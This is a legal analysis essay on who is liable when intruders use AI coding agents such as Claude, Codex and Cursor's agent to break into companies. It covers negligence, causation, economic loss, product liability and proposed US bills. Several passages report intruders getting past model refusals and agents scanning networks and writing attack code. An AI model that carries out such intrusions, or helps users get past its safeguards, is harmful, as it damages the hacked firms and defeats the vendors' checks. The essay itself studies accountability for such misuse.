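Anat Lior, an assistant professor of law at Drexel University, told Axios that the companies developing the most advanced models are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. Companies that host or deploy a model may also deserve a share of the responsibility when their own choices contribute to the harm. In a product like Cursor, the deployer decides how to check new customers and how much freedom to give the agent, so carelessness in either decision would count against it.

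Lior also answers the complaint that nobody can prove fault inside a system as opaque as an AI model. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer that something was wrong without examining the software, because careful drivers don't run red lights. The inference is weaker when a user breaks into a system with an AI assistant's help, because a determined criminal may get past even a careful vendor. The break-in alone proves little, so a claimant would need the vendor's logs.

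How much a victim can collect from the vendor also depends on how the state treats defendants who can't pay. Suppose a manufacturer loses $4.0m in a break-in and the intruder can't pay. A jury puts 60 per cent of the blame on the intruder, 25 per cent on the vendor, 10 per cent on the deployer and 5 per cent on the manufacturer. If each party pays only its own share, the manufacturer collects $1.0m from the vendor and $0.4m from the deployer, and loses the intruder's $2.4m. Under joint and several liability, the vendor could have to pay $3.8m. Many US states have limited joint and several liability, so victims there may be able to collect only the vendor's own share from the vendor.

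### The Senate push of September 2026

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced a liability bill on 29 September 2026, the day before the Senate homeland security subcommittee he chairs held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he wanted AI companies to be liable for reckless design, users to be liable for reckless deployment, and both to face criminal penalties for hacking. He called AI agents a product and said that if a recklessly made one causes serious damage, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* described the push as bipartisan and as covering both misuse of the models and agents that go rogue.

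On 1 October Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Chinese-language news report, gives its main terms. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as follows:

- An operator would face criminal and civil liability for running an agent while knowing that it would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
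- A developer would face the same liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.
- The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could prosecute operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire in hacking offences.

The developer's standard is closer to negligence than to the reckless design Hawley described two days earlier, because recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. The difference matters a great deal if executives could go to prison, as Murphy said they might.

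On these terms, the bill would probably cover the manufacturer's case. Any vendor that reports on criminals using its agent knows that the agent can hack, so the dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable. The drafters would also have to deal with the Act's existing ban on suits over negligently designed software, which might otherwise defeat such a civil claim.

The current Act was written for human hackers. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. A vendor seldom knows those facts when a customer secretly plans a break-in. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, doubted that an amendment would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

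Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified at the hearing, suggested going further. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm proposed letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the Act when an agent commits a cyberattack. He also proposed strict liability when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death. The strict rule would not cover the manufacturer's financial loss.

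Reports conflict on whether the senators had introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had, LaCasse described plans to introduce it, and Hawley's own press release, carried by Targeted News Service, used the word "announced". None of these reports mentions a vote. The politics are also difficult, because most of the subcommittee's other Republicans stressed competition with China, and the Democrats concentrated on mandatory safety standards.

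The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would class AI systems as products. According to *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, it would also make developers liable when a lack of reasonable care causes harm. The magazine argued that the bill would set American AI back. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were also discussing a "duty of care" for AI developers in September 2026. Under that proposal, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This might prevent some intrusions but would not compensate anyone.

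The proposal closest to the manufacturer's position is the draft CLAIM Act, which US Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 7 October (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It would make it easier for people who have no contract with the developer to sue when AI agents cause harm.

### Small and open-weight developers

Kahn warns that strict liability could hold back open-source AI. A large vendor can absorb a $4.0m claim or insure against it, but a university group that publishes a model may not be able to, and it cannot supervise a model that people have already downloaded. Defenders use these models too. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defence and transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes this,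 though his company sells access to hosted models that compete with open ones.

One reply is that a negligence rule can require only precautions the developer could take, such as testing a model's hacking ability before release. That addresses the worry about small developers better than the worry about crime, because capable criminals already use open-weight models. If only hosted vendors face real liability, more intruders will move to models that nobody monitors, and their victims will have no solvent company to sue. Compulsory insurance of the kind Weil proposes would protect those victims, but the premiums would burden the smallest developers most.

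### Vendors entering their customers' business

Kahn also warns that liability might push AI companies to compete with their customers. A vendor that pays for what happens in a deployer's product has a reason to stop supplying the deployer and sell the product itself. In the invented example, the deployer pays the vendor $1.2m a year, so a single $4.0m claim would cost the vendor more than three years of fees. If the vendor sold the coding product directly, it could check every customer and keep the whole subscription price. Anthropic and OpenAI already compete with their own customers in this way.

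The vendor has less drastic options. It can demand an indemnity, charge more or require deployers to monitor their users. Direct sales might even reduce crime, because one company would see both the customer and the requests. But buyers would have fewer products to choose from, and the rule would benefit the vendors it was supposed to discipline.

### How much did the assistant add?

A claimant normally has to show that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. This is easier when the intruder is unskilled. The amateur whose logs OALABS recovered probably couldn't have entered 14 companies without Claude's expertise. It is harder with the state-sponsored group, because skilled hackers might have entered the same systems more slowly without Claude. A vendor could accept that its model made the attack faster and still deny that it caused a given victim's loss.

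Speed can be a cause, though. An intruder working by hand can't try 1,200 sites, so without the assistant, most victims of such a campaign would probably have been left alone. This argument is convincing for the campaign as a whole but less so for any one firm, which might have been among the few attacked anyway.

When an intruder has used several models, a court might adapt the approach in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), where the California Supreme Court let a woman sue makers of the drug DES without proving which of them had made the pills her mother took. Each company was liable according to its share of the market. Those companies had all made the same drug, but models differ in how readily they refuse, so a careful vendor would object to paying for harm caused by a lax one. Logs are a better solution where they exist, because a court can order each vendor to produce them, and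 they may show whose model wrote the code that got the intruder in.

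## Does the intruder's crime cut off the vendor's negligence?

Logs showing whose model wrote the code would support only part of the manufacturer's negligence claim. The manufacturer would have to prove that the vendor owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused the intrusion, that the harm falls within the scope of the vendor's liability, and that courts compensate this kind of loss. If it fails on any of these, it recovers nothing. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* treats negligence as the only sort of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law, so a hacked firm's lawyers would probably start there.

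The vendor's lawyers can raise the intruder's crime under several of these headings. Arguing only that the crime was a superseding cause would probably fail, because US courts have moved away from that defence where the crime was foreseeable. They have a better chance of arguing that the vendor owed a stranger no duty, at least when the stranger lost only money.

### Crimes as superseding causes

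Judges once tended to treat the last wrongdoer as the only one who counted. If a landlord left the street door unlocked and a thief walked in, the theft was the thief's doing alone. The Restatement (Third) of Torts takes a different approach. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes it as a summary of US common law, and many courts follow it although it doesn't bind them. Two of its rules matter here:

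- Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with somebody else's misconduct, or permits it.
- Under section 34, when an independent act also helped cause the harm, the defendant answers only for harm that results from the risks that made its own conduct careless.

Suppose a user breaks into someone else's system, and a court finds that the vendor's safeguards were careless because they did too little to prevent such break-ins. The break-in is the kind of harm the safeguards should have prevented, so under section 34 the user's crime does not end the vendor's liability. The vendor would avoid liability only for other kinds of harm, such as a car crash on the way to repair the hacked servers.

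Courts reached similar results before the Restatement did. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court in Washington held a landlord liable for an assault on a tenant. The landlord had known of assaults in the building's common areas and had stopped employing a doorman. The Colorado Supreme Court (2024) described a more recent case, in which a man sued a taxi company after he was hurt while helping a driver under attack. The appeals court in that case had reasoned that even a deliberate crime does not break the chain of causation if the crime was foreseeable and the harm was one of the foreseeable risks.

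Some judges have applied the same reasoning to hackers. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves had taken employees' records from a hospital group's computers. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the theft did not remove the employer's duty to secure the records. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia hearing the Capital One breach litigation treated the question as one of foreseeability and let customers' negligence claims proceed.

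Foreseeability should be easy to prove against a large AI vendor. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that many of these companies publicly acknowledge that people may seriously misuse their models. But the paper also warns that foreseeability is a flexible concept, and that judges sometimes call a harm unforeseeable because making the defendant pay seems unfair.

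### Whether a vendor owes strangers any care

A judge normally decides whether the defendant owed a duty, and a ruling that it did not ends the case before a jury hears it. Several courts have ruled that companies owed no duty to people harmed when criminals misused their products. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed shooting victims no duty to market their guns more carefully. It repeated the general rule that a defendant need not control other people's conduct, even where it could do so in practice. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeals court rejected the World Trade Center owner's claim against fertiliser makers over the 1993 bombing, finding neither a duty nor proximate cause, the older name for scope of liability.

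The Restatement leaves room for such rulings. A comment to section 19 recommends that judges consider the public policy behind a claim when the alleged negligence consists of ordinary commerce. Its examples include court rulings that car dealers need not check whether buyers have driving licences. In Ramakrishnan's AI example, a model teaches coding so well that a novice learns enough to hack into a crypto wallet and steal its contents. It seems implausible to hold the developer liable merely for releasing the model. Ramakrishnan uses the example to argue against strict liability, but a judge might also cite it when deciding on duty. The example is weaker where the model does more than teach, as in the recorded intrusions, where the agent itself scanned the networks and wrote the attack code.

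In a 1999 essay, *Enabling Torts*, the Stanford law professor Robert Rabin argued that courts were beginning to hold people liable for carelessly making someone else's wrong possible. One of his main examples was *Vince v. Wilson* (1989). A woman had paid for her great-nephew's car although she knew he abused drugs or alcohol and had failed several driving tests. He drove recklessly and injured a passenger, and the Vermont Supreme Court let the passenger sue both the woman and the car dealer.

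Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, reply that *Vince* is an outlier and that the Restatement presents a reform as if it were existing law. They list courts that refused to hold banks liable for lending to bad drivers, insurers for covering them, and phone makers for distracting drivers. On their reading, the law recognises a narrower wrong called negligent entrustment. The defendant must control something dangerous, almost always a car or a gun, and let someone use it despite knowing, or in some states having reason to know, that the person is unfit. The great majority of states that have considered the question hold that an outright sale doesn't count, because the seller has given up control.

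This narrower rule helps developers of open-weight models but could hurt vendors that host their own models. A vendor that can cut off any customer at any moment is much like an owner who lends out a car one trip at a time. The claimant would still have to show that the vendor knew, or should have known, that the customer was unfit. A vendor has plenty of warning about a customer who keeps asking for help with break-ins, but none about a new customer who signs up with a false name and a valid card.

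The car analogy also helps people whose accounts are used by thieves. When a thief takes a car with the keys in it and hits someone, states that reject a claim against the owner outnumber those that allow one by about two to one, and many others allow a claim only if the owner ignored a heightened risk of theft. The web developer whose copy of Claude Code the amateur stole would therefore probably owe nothing to the 14 companies the amateur broke into, unless the developer had left the server open in some especially reckless way.

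The manufacturer's larger difficulty is that it had no relationship with the vendor. Landlords owe tenants protection from criminals partly because tenants depend on them for the building's security. Courts have sometimes relied instead on the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer. Parents may have to control their children, and since *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) therapists may have to protect people whom a patient threatens. No high court has yet treated a software company's relationship with its subscribers in the same way.

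Claimants have a way round this, because under section 37 of the Restatement they need a special relationship only if the defendant did nothing to create the risk. The vendor would say that it merely failed to stop a customer, while the manufacturer would say that the vendor ran a machine that carried out the attack. The manufacturer's description is more accurate for a case like the espionage campaign, where Claude did most of the hands-on work, but less so where the assistant only explained an error message.

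Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, argues that it would be odd for a software company to owe more care when a criminal causes a loss than when the company's own faulty update causes the same loss. If an update stops a business from trading, but nobody is hurt and no property is damaged, the business can seldom sue in tort. Musser would let people recover economic losses only if they have a contract with the developer or something close to one, as with professional malpractice. The manufacturer would then have no claim against the vendor. But Musser was writing mainly about flaws in software that the victim uses, and left the special problems of AI aside.

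Michael Rustad, a law professor, and Thomas Koenig, a sociologist, take the opposite view. In a 2005 article, they proposed a tort of negligent enablement of cybercrime, aimed at companies that sell insecure software. Lawfare's *Bad Code* quotes their complaint that the software industry tends to blame intrusions on skilled criminals and careless users. Their later article, *Extending Learned Hand's Negligence Formula to Information Security Breaches*, applied the theory to companies that fail to protect the personal data they hold. That makes the manufacturer a possible defendant too, because its customers could sue it over their stolen records. The theory has so far had more success against hacked firms than against the makers of the tools hackers use, as *Dittman* illustrates.

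### What a careful vendor would do

If a court accepts that the vendor owed a duty, the next dispute is over breach. Judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand wrote that leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

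In practice, a court compares the cost of an extra precaution with the expected loss it removes. If monitoring costs $100,000 a year and removes $200,000 of expected loss, a company that goes without it is careless. But suppose the monitoring also blocks honest security testers and costs them $150,000 a year in lost work. The full burden is then $250,000, so leaving the monitoring out becomes reasonable. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because it lets a court count benefits to outsiders in this way. A vendor will therefore build its case around its model's value to defenders.

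Rustad and Koenig concede that the formula is more useful for analysis than for calculation, because precise data rarely exist. In a 2006 survey they cite, the average direct cost of a data breach was $4.7m, but individual estimates ranged from $226,000 to $22m. A model vendor has better figures than most defendants for its own side of the formula, and a claimant could ask for them during the lawsuit.

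According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts also generally treat a defendant's failure to follow its industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. Vendors are now forming such a custom for their most capable models. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced a programme that lets users verify their identity to do high-risk security work, and when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June it diverted some sensitive requests to a less capable model. A hacked firm could ask why the vendor had not done the same with the model the intruder used. Vendors can reply that the dangers differ, and the custom for cheaper models is much less clear.

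A company can be negligent even when it follows its industry's usual practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand's court held the owners of two tugs liable for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although most tug owners did not supply them. A vendor that skips a cheap and effective check would be in a weak position even if all its competitors skip it too.

Published safety frameworks give a claimant more specific evidence. If a vendor announces that it tests every model for hacking ability before release, and then releases one untested, the claimant can put the broken promise before the jury. Courts usually treat a company's internal rules as evidence of what care requires, but they don't treat every breach of those rules as negligence. Doing so would punish vendors for promising more than the minimum.

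Breaking a safety statute can be stronger evidence of breach, and in some states it settles the question, but the statute has to be aimed at the kind of harm that occurred. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage, from a single incident. The manufacturer's $4.0m is far below that threshold. However, Ramakrishnan notes the legislature's finding that safety depends partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks, which suggests that it expected ordinary negligence law to keep applying. Complying with a safety statute does not normally prove that a company was careful, unless the legislature has provided otherwise.

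No set of refusals stops every determined user, and negligence law does not require vendors to achieve that. In *Posecai v. Wal-Mart* (1999), the Louisiana Supreme Court required a very high degree of foreseeability before a shop had to post security guards, but less for cheaper measures. Under that approach, a vendor would need strong warning signs before it had to assign people to review an account, but much weaker signs would be enough to require automatic suspension after repeated hacking requests.

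Each time the amateur got past a safeguard, the vendor could argue that an imperfect filter can still be reasonable. It would have more trouble explaining why it seems to have done nothing about the account afterwards. But his logs contain only nine refusals in more than 1,000 sessions, and an honest tester might set off as many. The account's sudden change from building websites to breaking into companies is probably better evidence that the vendor was careless.

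### Would he have got in anyway?

The manufacturer must also prove factual cause. Robertson (2009) explains that the evidence must make it more likely than not that the defendant's carelessness was a cause. Courts usually test this by imagining the same events without the careless conduct. A court would therefore ask what the intruder would have done if Claude had had reasonable safeguards, not if Claude had never existed.

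This question is easiest to ask about the amateur, because the researchers recovered his logs. If Claude had stopped helping him, he could have turned to OpenAI's Codex, another hosted model he was already using, whose safeguards fired only once. Anthropic could argue that he would have moved his work to Codex, and OpenAI could make the same argument about Claude.

An open-weight model would have been harder for the intruder to use, since he would have had to set it up without Claude's help. A court would have to consider which models he could have set up in early 2026, which may be very different from the models available by the time of a trial.

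Without any model, he would probably have failed at most of the 14 companies. He may have had some ability of his own, because he broke into the web developer's server before he had the copy of Claude that he found there. But he could have used one of the other Claude installations in his files to do that, and breaking into one person's rented server is a much smaller task than breaking into 14 companies.

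The amateur probably needed a model but may not have needed Claude, which is a problem for the claimant. A California appeals court faced a similar question in *Talbott v. Csakany* (1988), where the defendant had given a car to a bad driver. According to Goldberg and Zipursky, the claim failed because the claimant had no evidence that the driver could not have got a car from somebody else. If courts apply that rule to AI, a hacked firm will have to prove that the intruder had no adequate substitute, which becomes harder with each capable model released.

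The rule works poorly when several vendors are careless, since each can point to the others and none pays. Section 27 of the Restatement solves part of this problem. If two causes were at work and either would have been enough alone, both count, as when two fires merge and burn down a house. That would help a firm that the amateur attacked with Claude and Codex together, but not one he attacked with Claude alone when he could have used Codex instead.

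Even if the intruder had no substitute for the assistant, a claimant can lose because it must show a more than 50 per cent chance that the vendor's failure caused its loss. Suppose a better filter would stop four in ten intruders, and ten firms each lose $4m to intruders who got past the existing one. The better filter would have saved about $16m, so leaving it out was probably negligent. But each firm can show only a 40 per cent chance that it would have been spared, so all ten claims fail. If the filter would have stopped six in ten, all ten claims succeed, and the vendor pays $40m for a failure that caused about $24m of harm.

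Evidence about the particular break-in can avoid both results. Logs may show that the intruder gave up on a target after a refusal, or that he tried another model and got in on the same day. Some states also let patients recover part of their loss when a doctor's mistake reduced their chance of survival. Courts have mostly limited that rule to medical cases, but a hacked firm might ask a court to extend it.

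### The claim against the deployer

The same elements apply to a deployer, but the facts are often worse for it because it can see the whole course of a customer's work. The Aurora group used Cursor's agent for about seven weeks. Over a period that long, a deployer might see from its records that one customer was working inside several unrelated companies' networks. The vendor might not be able to piece this together from separate requests.

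Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, suggest treating those who put AI agents to work somewhat like employers. An employer can be liable when a worker harms a third party if it chose the worker without reasonable checks or failed to supervise them. A hacked firm could argue that a deployer should have tested how easily users could trick its agent and should have monitored it afterwards. The comparison is imperfect because the agent in an ordinary intrusion follows the intruder's instructions, which makes the deployer more like an agency that supplies a temporary worker and lets the customer give the orders.

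Factual cause is also easier to prove against a deployer whose product offers models from several vendors than against any one of those vendors. If one vendor's model refuses, the intruder can switch to another, so a single vendor's carelessness may have made no difference. Closing the intruder's account would have cut off his access to all the models in the product. He could still have opened an account with a competitor, but he would have had to start again there.

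Breach is less certain. A small deployer may have relied on the vendor's filters, and a jury could find that reasonable if the vendor had described them as effective. The jury would be less sympathetic if the vendor had told the deployer in its terms to do its own monitoring.

### When the loss is only money

Sections 19 and 34 come from the part of the Restatement that covers physical and emotional harm. A separate volume covers economic harm, and it starts from the opposite position, that there is no general duty to avoid causing other people economic loss by accident. Courts call this the economic loss rule. It leaves companies that have a contract with each other to the remedies they negotiated, and it is meant to prevent unlimited liability to strangers. One careless act can cost thousands of businesses money. For example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused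 about $10bn of losses in 2024.

The rule's effect on the manufacturer depends partly on what the intruder did. If he only copied files, every machine still works, and the $4.0m is pure economic loss. If his software left production equipment unusable, the damage is physical, and the manufacturer can generally also recover the profit it lost as a result. The outcome is less certain for wiped or encrypted data, because courts disagree about whether data count as property. Recovery of the $0.8m for repairs and the $2.0m of lost profit could depend on that question.

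The rule varies between states, and hacked companies' customers, employees and banks have tested it many times:

| Case | Law | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sovereign Bank v. BJ's* (2008) | Pennsylvania | Card-issuing bank against retailer | Barred |
| *In re TJX* (2009) | Massachusetts | Card-issuing banks against retailer | Barred |
| *Lone Star v. Heartland* (2013) | New Jersey | Card-issuing banks against payment processor | Allowed to proceed |
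| *In re Target* (2014) | Eleven states | Customers against retailer | Not barred on its face in six |
| *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018) | Pennsylvania | Employees against employer | Allowed to proceed |
| *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck* (2018) | Illinois and Missouri | Card-issuing banks against grocer | Barred |

Two decisions under Pennsylvania law reached opposite results. In *Dittman*, the state's supreme court decided that the economic loss rule does not block a claim when the duty exists independently of any contract, and found such a duty because the employer had collected the data and stored it insecurely. Florida has gone further and limited the rule to product liability cases.

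Even the favourable rulings are of limited help against a model vendor. The defendants in all six cases held or processed information that belonged to the claimants or affected them directly, whereas the vendor had none of the manufacturer's data. New Jersey's approach may be the most promising, because its courts let a particularly foreseeable group of victims recover. But almost any company with a computer could be an intruder's target, so the group would be very large.

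If California law applied, the manufacturer would probably lose on this point. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a huge gas leak drove residents from their homes, and nearby businesses lost their customers. The state's supreme court refused to let the businesses recover, since they had suffered no injury or property damage and had no special relationship with the gas company. The manufacturer's claim seems weaker than theirs because it could have been anywhere, whereas the businesses were all in a known neighbourhood.

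Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things which would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. The duty would cover economic loss. Breaking into a stranger's network is such an act whoever asked for it, so the proposal appears to cover the vendor. It would be narrower than general liability for lost money, because it would apply only when the model itself did something seriously wrong. Judges could adopt it without legislation, but it would clearly depart from existing doctrine.

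### The same claim in England

English courts are less willing to make one person pay for another's crime. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals started a fire in an empty cinema and it spread to neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the owner was not liable. Lord Goff said there is no general duty to prevent strangers from doing deliberate harm, but he allowed some exceptions, including one for people who carelessly create a source of danger that others may foreseeably set off. His example was a man who keeps a large stock of fireworks in an unlocked shed, where boys find them and set them off. A hacked firm would compare a poorly guarded hacking agent to the fireworks. It would also have to overcome the English rule on economic loss. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors cut a factory's power cable, and the factory recovered for the metal that spoiled in the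 furnace and the lost profit on it, but not for the profit on metal it couldn't melt while the power was off. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), the High Court struck out a shopper's negligence claim against a hacked electronics retailer and left him with a claim under data protection law. That law regulates whoever handles the personal data, so it would seldom apply to the company whose model the intruder used.

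### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act leaves open

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act gives victims a civil claim in section 1030(g) of title 18 of the US Code. A firm can sue within two years if it lost at least $5,000 within a year or if the intrusion caused certain other harms. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 added the section's bar on claims "for the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware".

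The bar makes little difference to a claim against a careless vendor, because the section allows suits only against "the violator". The offences in the Act require intentional or knowing conduct, such as deliberately entering a computer without permission. A vendor whose filters were weak has committed none of them, so the manufacturer's claim under the Act would fail even if Congress repealed the bar. A vendor that knowingly helped an intruder might have committed one, and the bar, which covers only negligence, would not clearly protect it.

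The bar covers only actions "under this subsection", so state negligence claims survive. The customers in the Target and Capital One cases brought theirs while the bar was in force. Vendors can still cite it as a sign of national policy, arguing that Congress considered liability for insecure software and decided against it. A state judge who already doubts that a duty exists might find that persuasive. But Congress limited the bar to one kind of lawsuit, and judges usually want clearer words before concluding that a federal statute has displaced state tort law.

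Much of a hosted vendor's alleged carelessness is also in how it runs the service, such as approving a customer, ignoring warnings or leaving an account open, rather than in design or manufacture. The distinction would matter if Congress gave victims a federal claim against careless AI companies but left the present wording in place.

### The ruling that would decide it

A state supreme court could settle most of the manufacturer's case by deciding whether the host of an AI model owes strangers reasonable care to keep its users from hacking them when the only loss is money. If the court finds no such duty, as existing law in most states suggests, a judge will dismiss the claim before the manufacturer sees the vendor's logs. The first successful claim will more likely come from a hospital patient injured in a hack or a factory whose machines are wrecked, because the economic loss rule wouldn't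 bar those claims.

If the court answers yes, what the intruder did after the model refused to help will decide many cases. A log showing that he gave up on the manufacturer and moved on to easier targets would be strong evidence that better safeguards would have protected the manufacturer. If he switched to another model and broke in within an hour, the vendor would probably win.

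## Is an assistant that helps an intruder a defective product?

A factory owner whose machines an intruder has wrecked could sue under strict product liability as well as negligence, and would then not have to prove carelessness. But the hacked firm first has to show that a hosted AI assistant is a product at all, and that someone who never used it can sue when a user's crime caused the harm. (Product liability lawyers call the maker of a product its manufacturer. Here "the manufacturer" remains the hacked firm in the invented example, and the maker of the model is the vendor.)

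### Products, services and information

The 1998 Restatement volume on product liability defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count if their distribution and use are similar enough. Software fits this definition badly, because a program on a disk looks like a product, while a program that runs on the vendor's servers for a monthly fee looks more like a service.

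Courts have mostly refused to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product, but suggested that software might be one if it failed to do what it was designed to do.

*Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) is an awkward precedent for hacked firms that want to sue an AI vendor over a defective product. New Jersey judges used a scoring program to help decide which defendants to release before trial. A man they released allegedly murdered June Rodgers's son a few days later, and she sued the foundation behind the program. A federal appeals court ruled that the program was not a product, partly because it only gave guidance and partly because nobody distributed it commercially. An AI vendor could also argue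 that its assistant only gives guidance, but it couldn't use the second reason because it distributes the assistant commercially.

Some judges now look at software one feature at a time. In 2023, a federal judge in California hearing the mass litigation over teenagers and social media separated design features that resembled parts of a physical product from the ideas that users posted. That year, a California state judge said Facebook was more like a service than a product, but did not decide how to classify its recommendation algorithms.

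### What the chatbot cases have decided

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app in which people talk to AI characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old user, killed himself in 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, refused to dismiss most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She treated the app as a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and tools for reporting problems, and the characters' human mannerisms.

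The manufacturer could rely on two parts of this ruling. If a missing age check is a defect in an app, a missing identity check for security work could be one too. The judge also let Garcia pursue Google as a component supplier, because she alleged that Google originally built the underlying model and helped to integrate it into the app. A vendor whose model runs inside a deployer's coding product might likewise be liable if the model itself was defective or the vendor substantially helped to integrate it. A vendor that only sold the deployer standard access would have a better defence to the integration theory.

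But a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true. Nobody has proved that the app was defective or that a defect caused the death. Judge Conway refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the reasoning. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, treats the case as evidence that courts are extending to AI systems the approach they take to social media. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early wins like this one may give claimants false hope.

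The later cases have produced plenty of filings but very little law:

| Case | Harm | Latest reported step | Ruling on product status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* (federal court, Florida) | Suicide of a user | Survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025; later settled | A product as far as the claims concern the app's features |
| Twelve suits against OpenAI (state court, San Francisco) | Mainly suicides and mental harm | Coordination order, February 2026 | None |
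| Soelberg suit against OpenAI (federal court, California) | User killed his mother and himself | Judge refused to dismiss or pause it, April 2026 | None |
| Suit against Google (federal court, San Jose) | Suicide of the claimant's son | Google's motion to dismiss, May 2026 | None reported |
| Florida State University suits against OpenAI (federal court, Florida) | User shot people on a campus | OpenAI's motions to dismiss, September and October 2026 | None reported |

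National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) compares the San Francisco proceedings to large-scale products litigation, but the order only brings the cases together. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the Soelberg decision concerned a rule about parallel cases in state and federal courts. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports Google's argument in the San Jose case that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable targets for product liability.

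Claimants' lawyers are preparing for the possibility that courts will not treat an AI assistant as a product. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges a design defect and a failure to warn under strict liability, then alleges both again as negligence. The negligence claims may survive if a judge rules that ChatGPT is a service. A hacked firm would probably plead both kinds of claim too.

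### Outsiders hurt by a user's crime

A victim's claim does not fail just because the victim didn't buy the product. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car with a defective drive shaft crashed into another vehicle, and California's highest court let the people in the other vehicle sue the maker. Florida's highest court extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976.

The user's crime is a harder obstacle for a hacked company suing the vendor. In 1993 a gunman shot passengers on a New York commuter train with hollow-point bullets, which expand on impact. In *McCarthy v. Olin* (1997), a federal appeals court rejected the victims' claim against the bullets' maker because the bullets had worked as designed. A vendor would similarly argue that its assistant worked as designed, since security testers pay for help finding weaknesses in software. The hacked company could reply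 that a bullet cannot check who is firing it, and that bullets are meant to injure people, whereas no mainstream vendor sells its assistant for breaking into strangers' networks.

The Florida State cases are the closest current parallel, because some of the claimants are outsiders harmed by a user's attack. One is a widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company also denies that ChatGPT is a product or that it is defective, and denies liability for the criminal use of factual information.

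Hacked firms have a stronger case than the shooting victims in one respect, because in the recorded intrusions the agent itself ran the commands, which is far more than giving a criminal facts. Their case is weaker in another, because most hacked firms lose money, while the shooting victims suffered physical injuries. Strict product liability has its own version of the economic loss rule, which would limit the manufacturer's recovery much as the rule does in negligence.

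Gary Rinkerman, a lawyer, lists a possible duty to identify likely misuse among the core issues in the Florida cases. In *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, he called Florida especially active and was unsure whether other states would follow it. Florida's attorney general also sued OpenAI in June 2026.

### Was there a better design?

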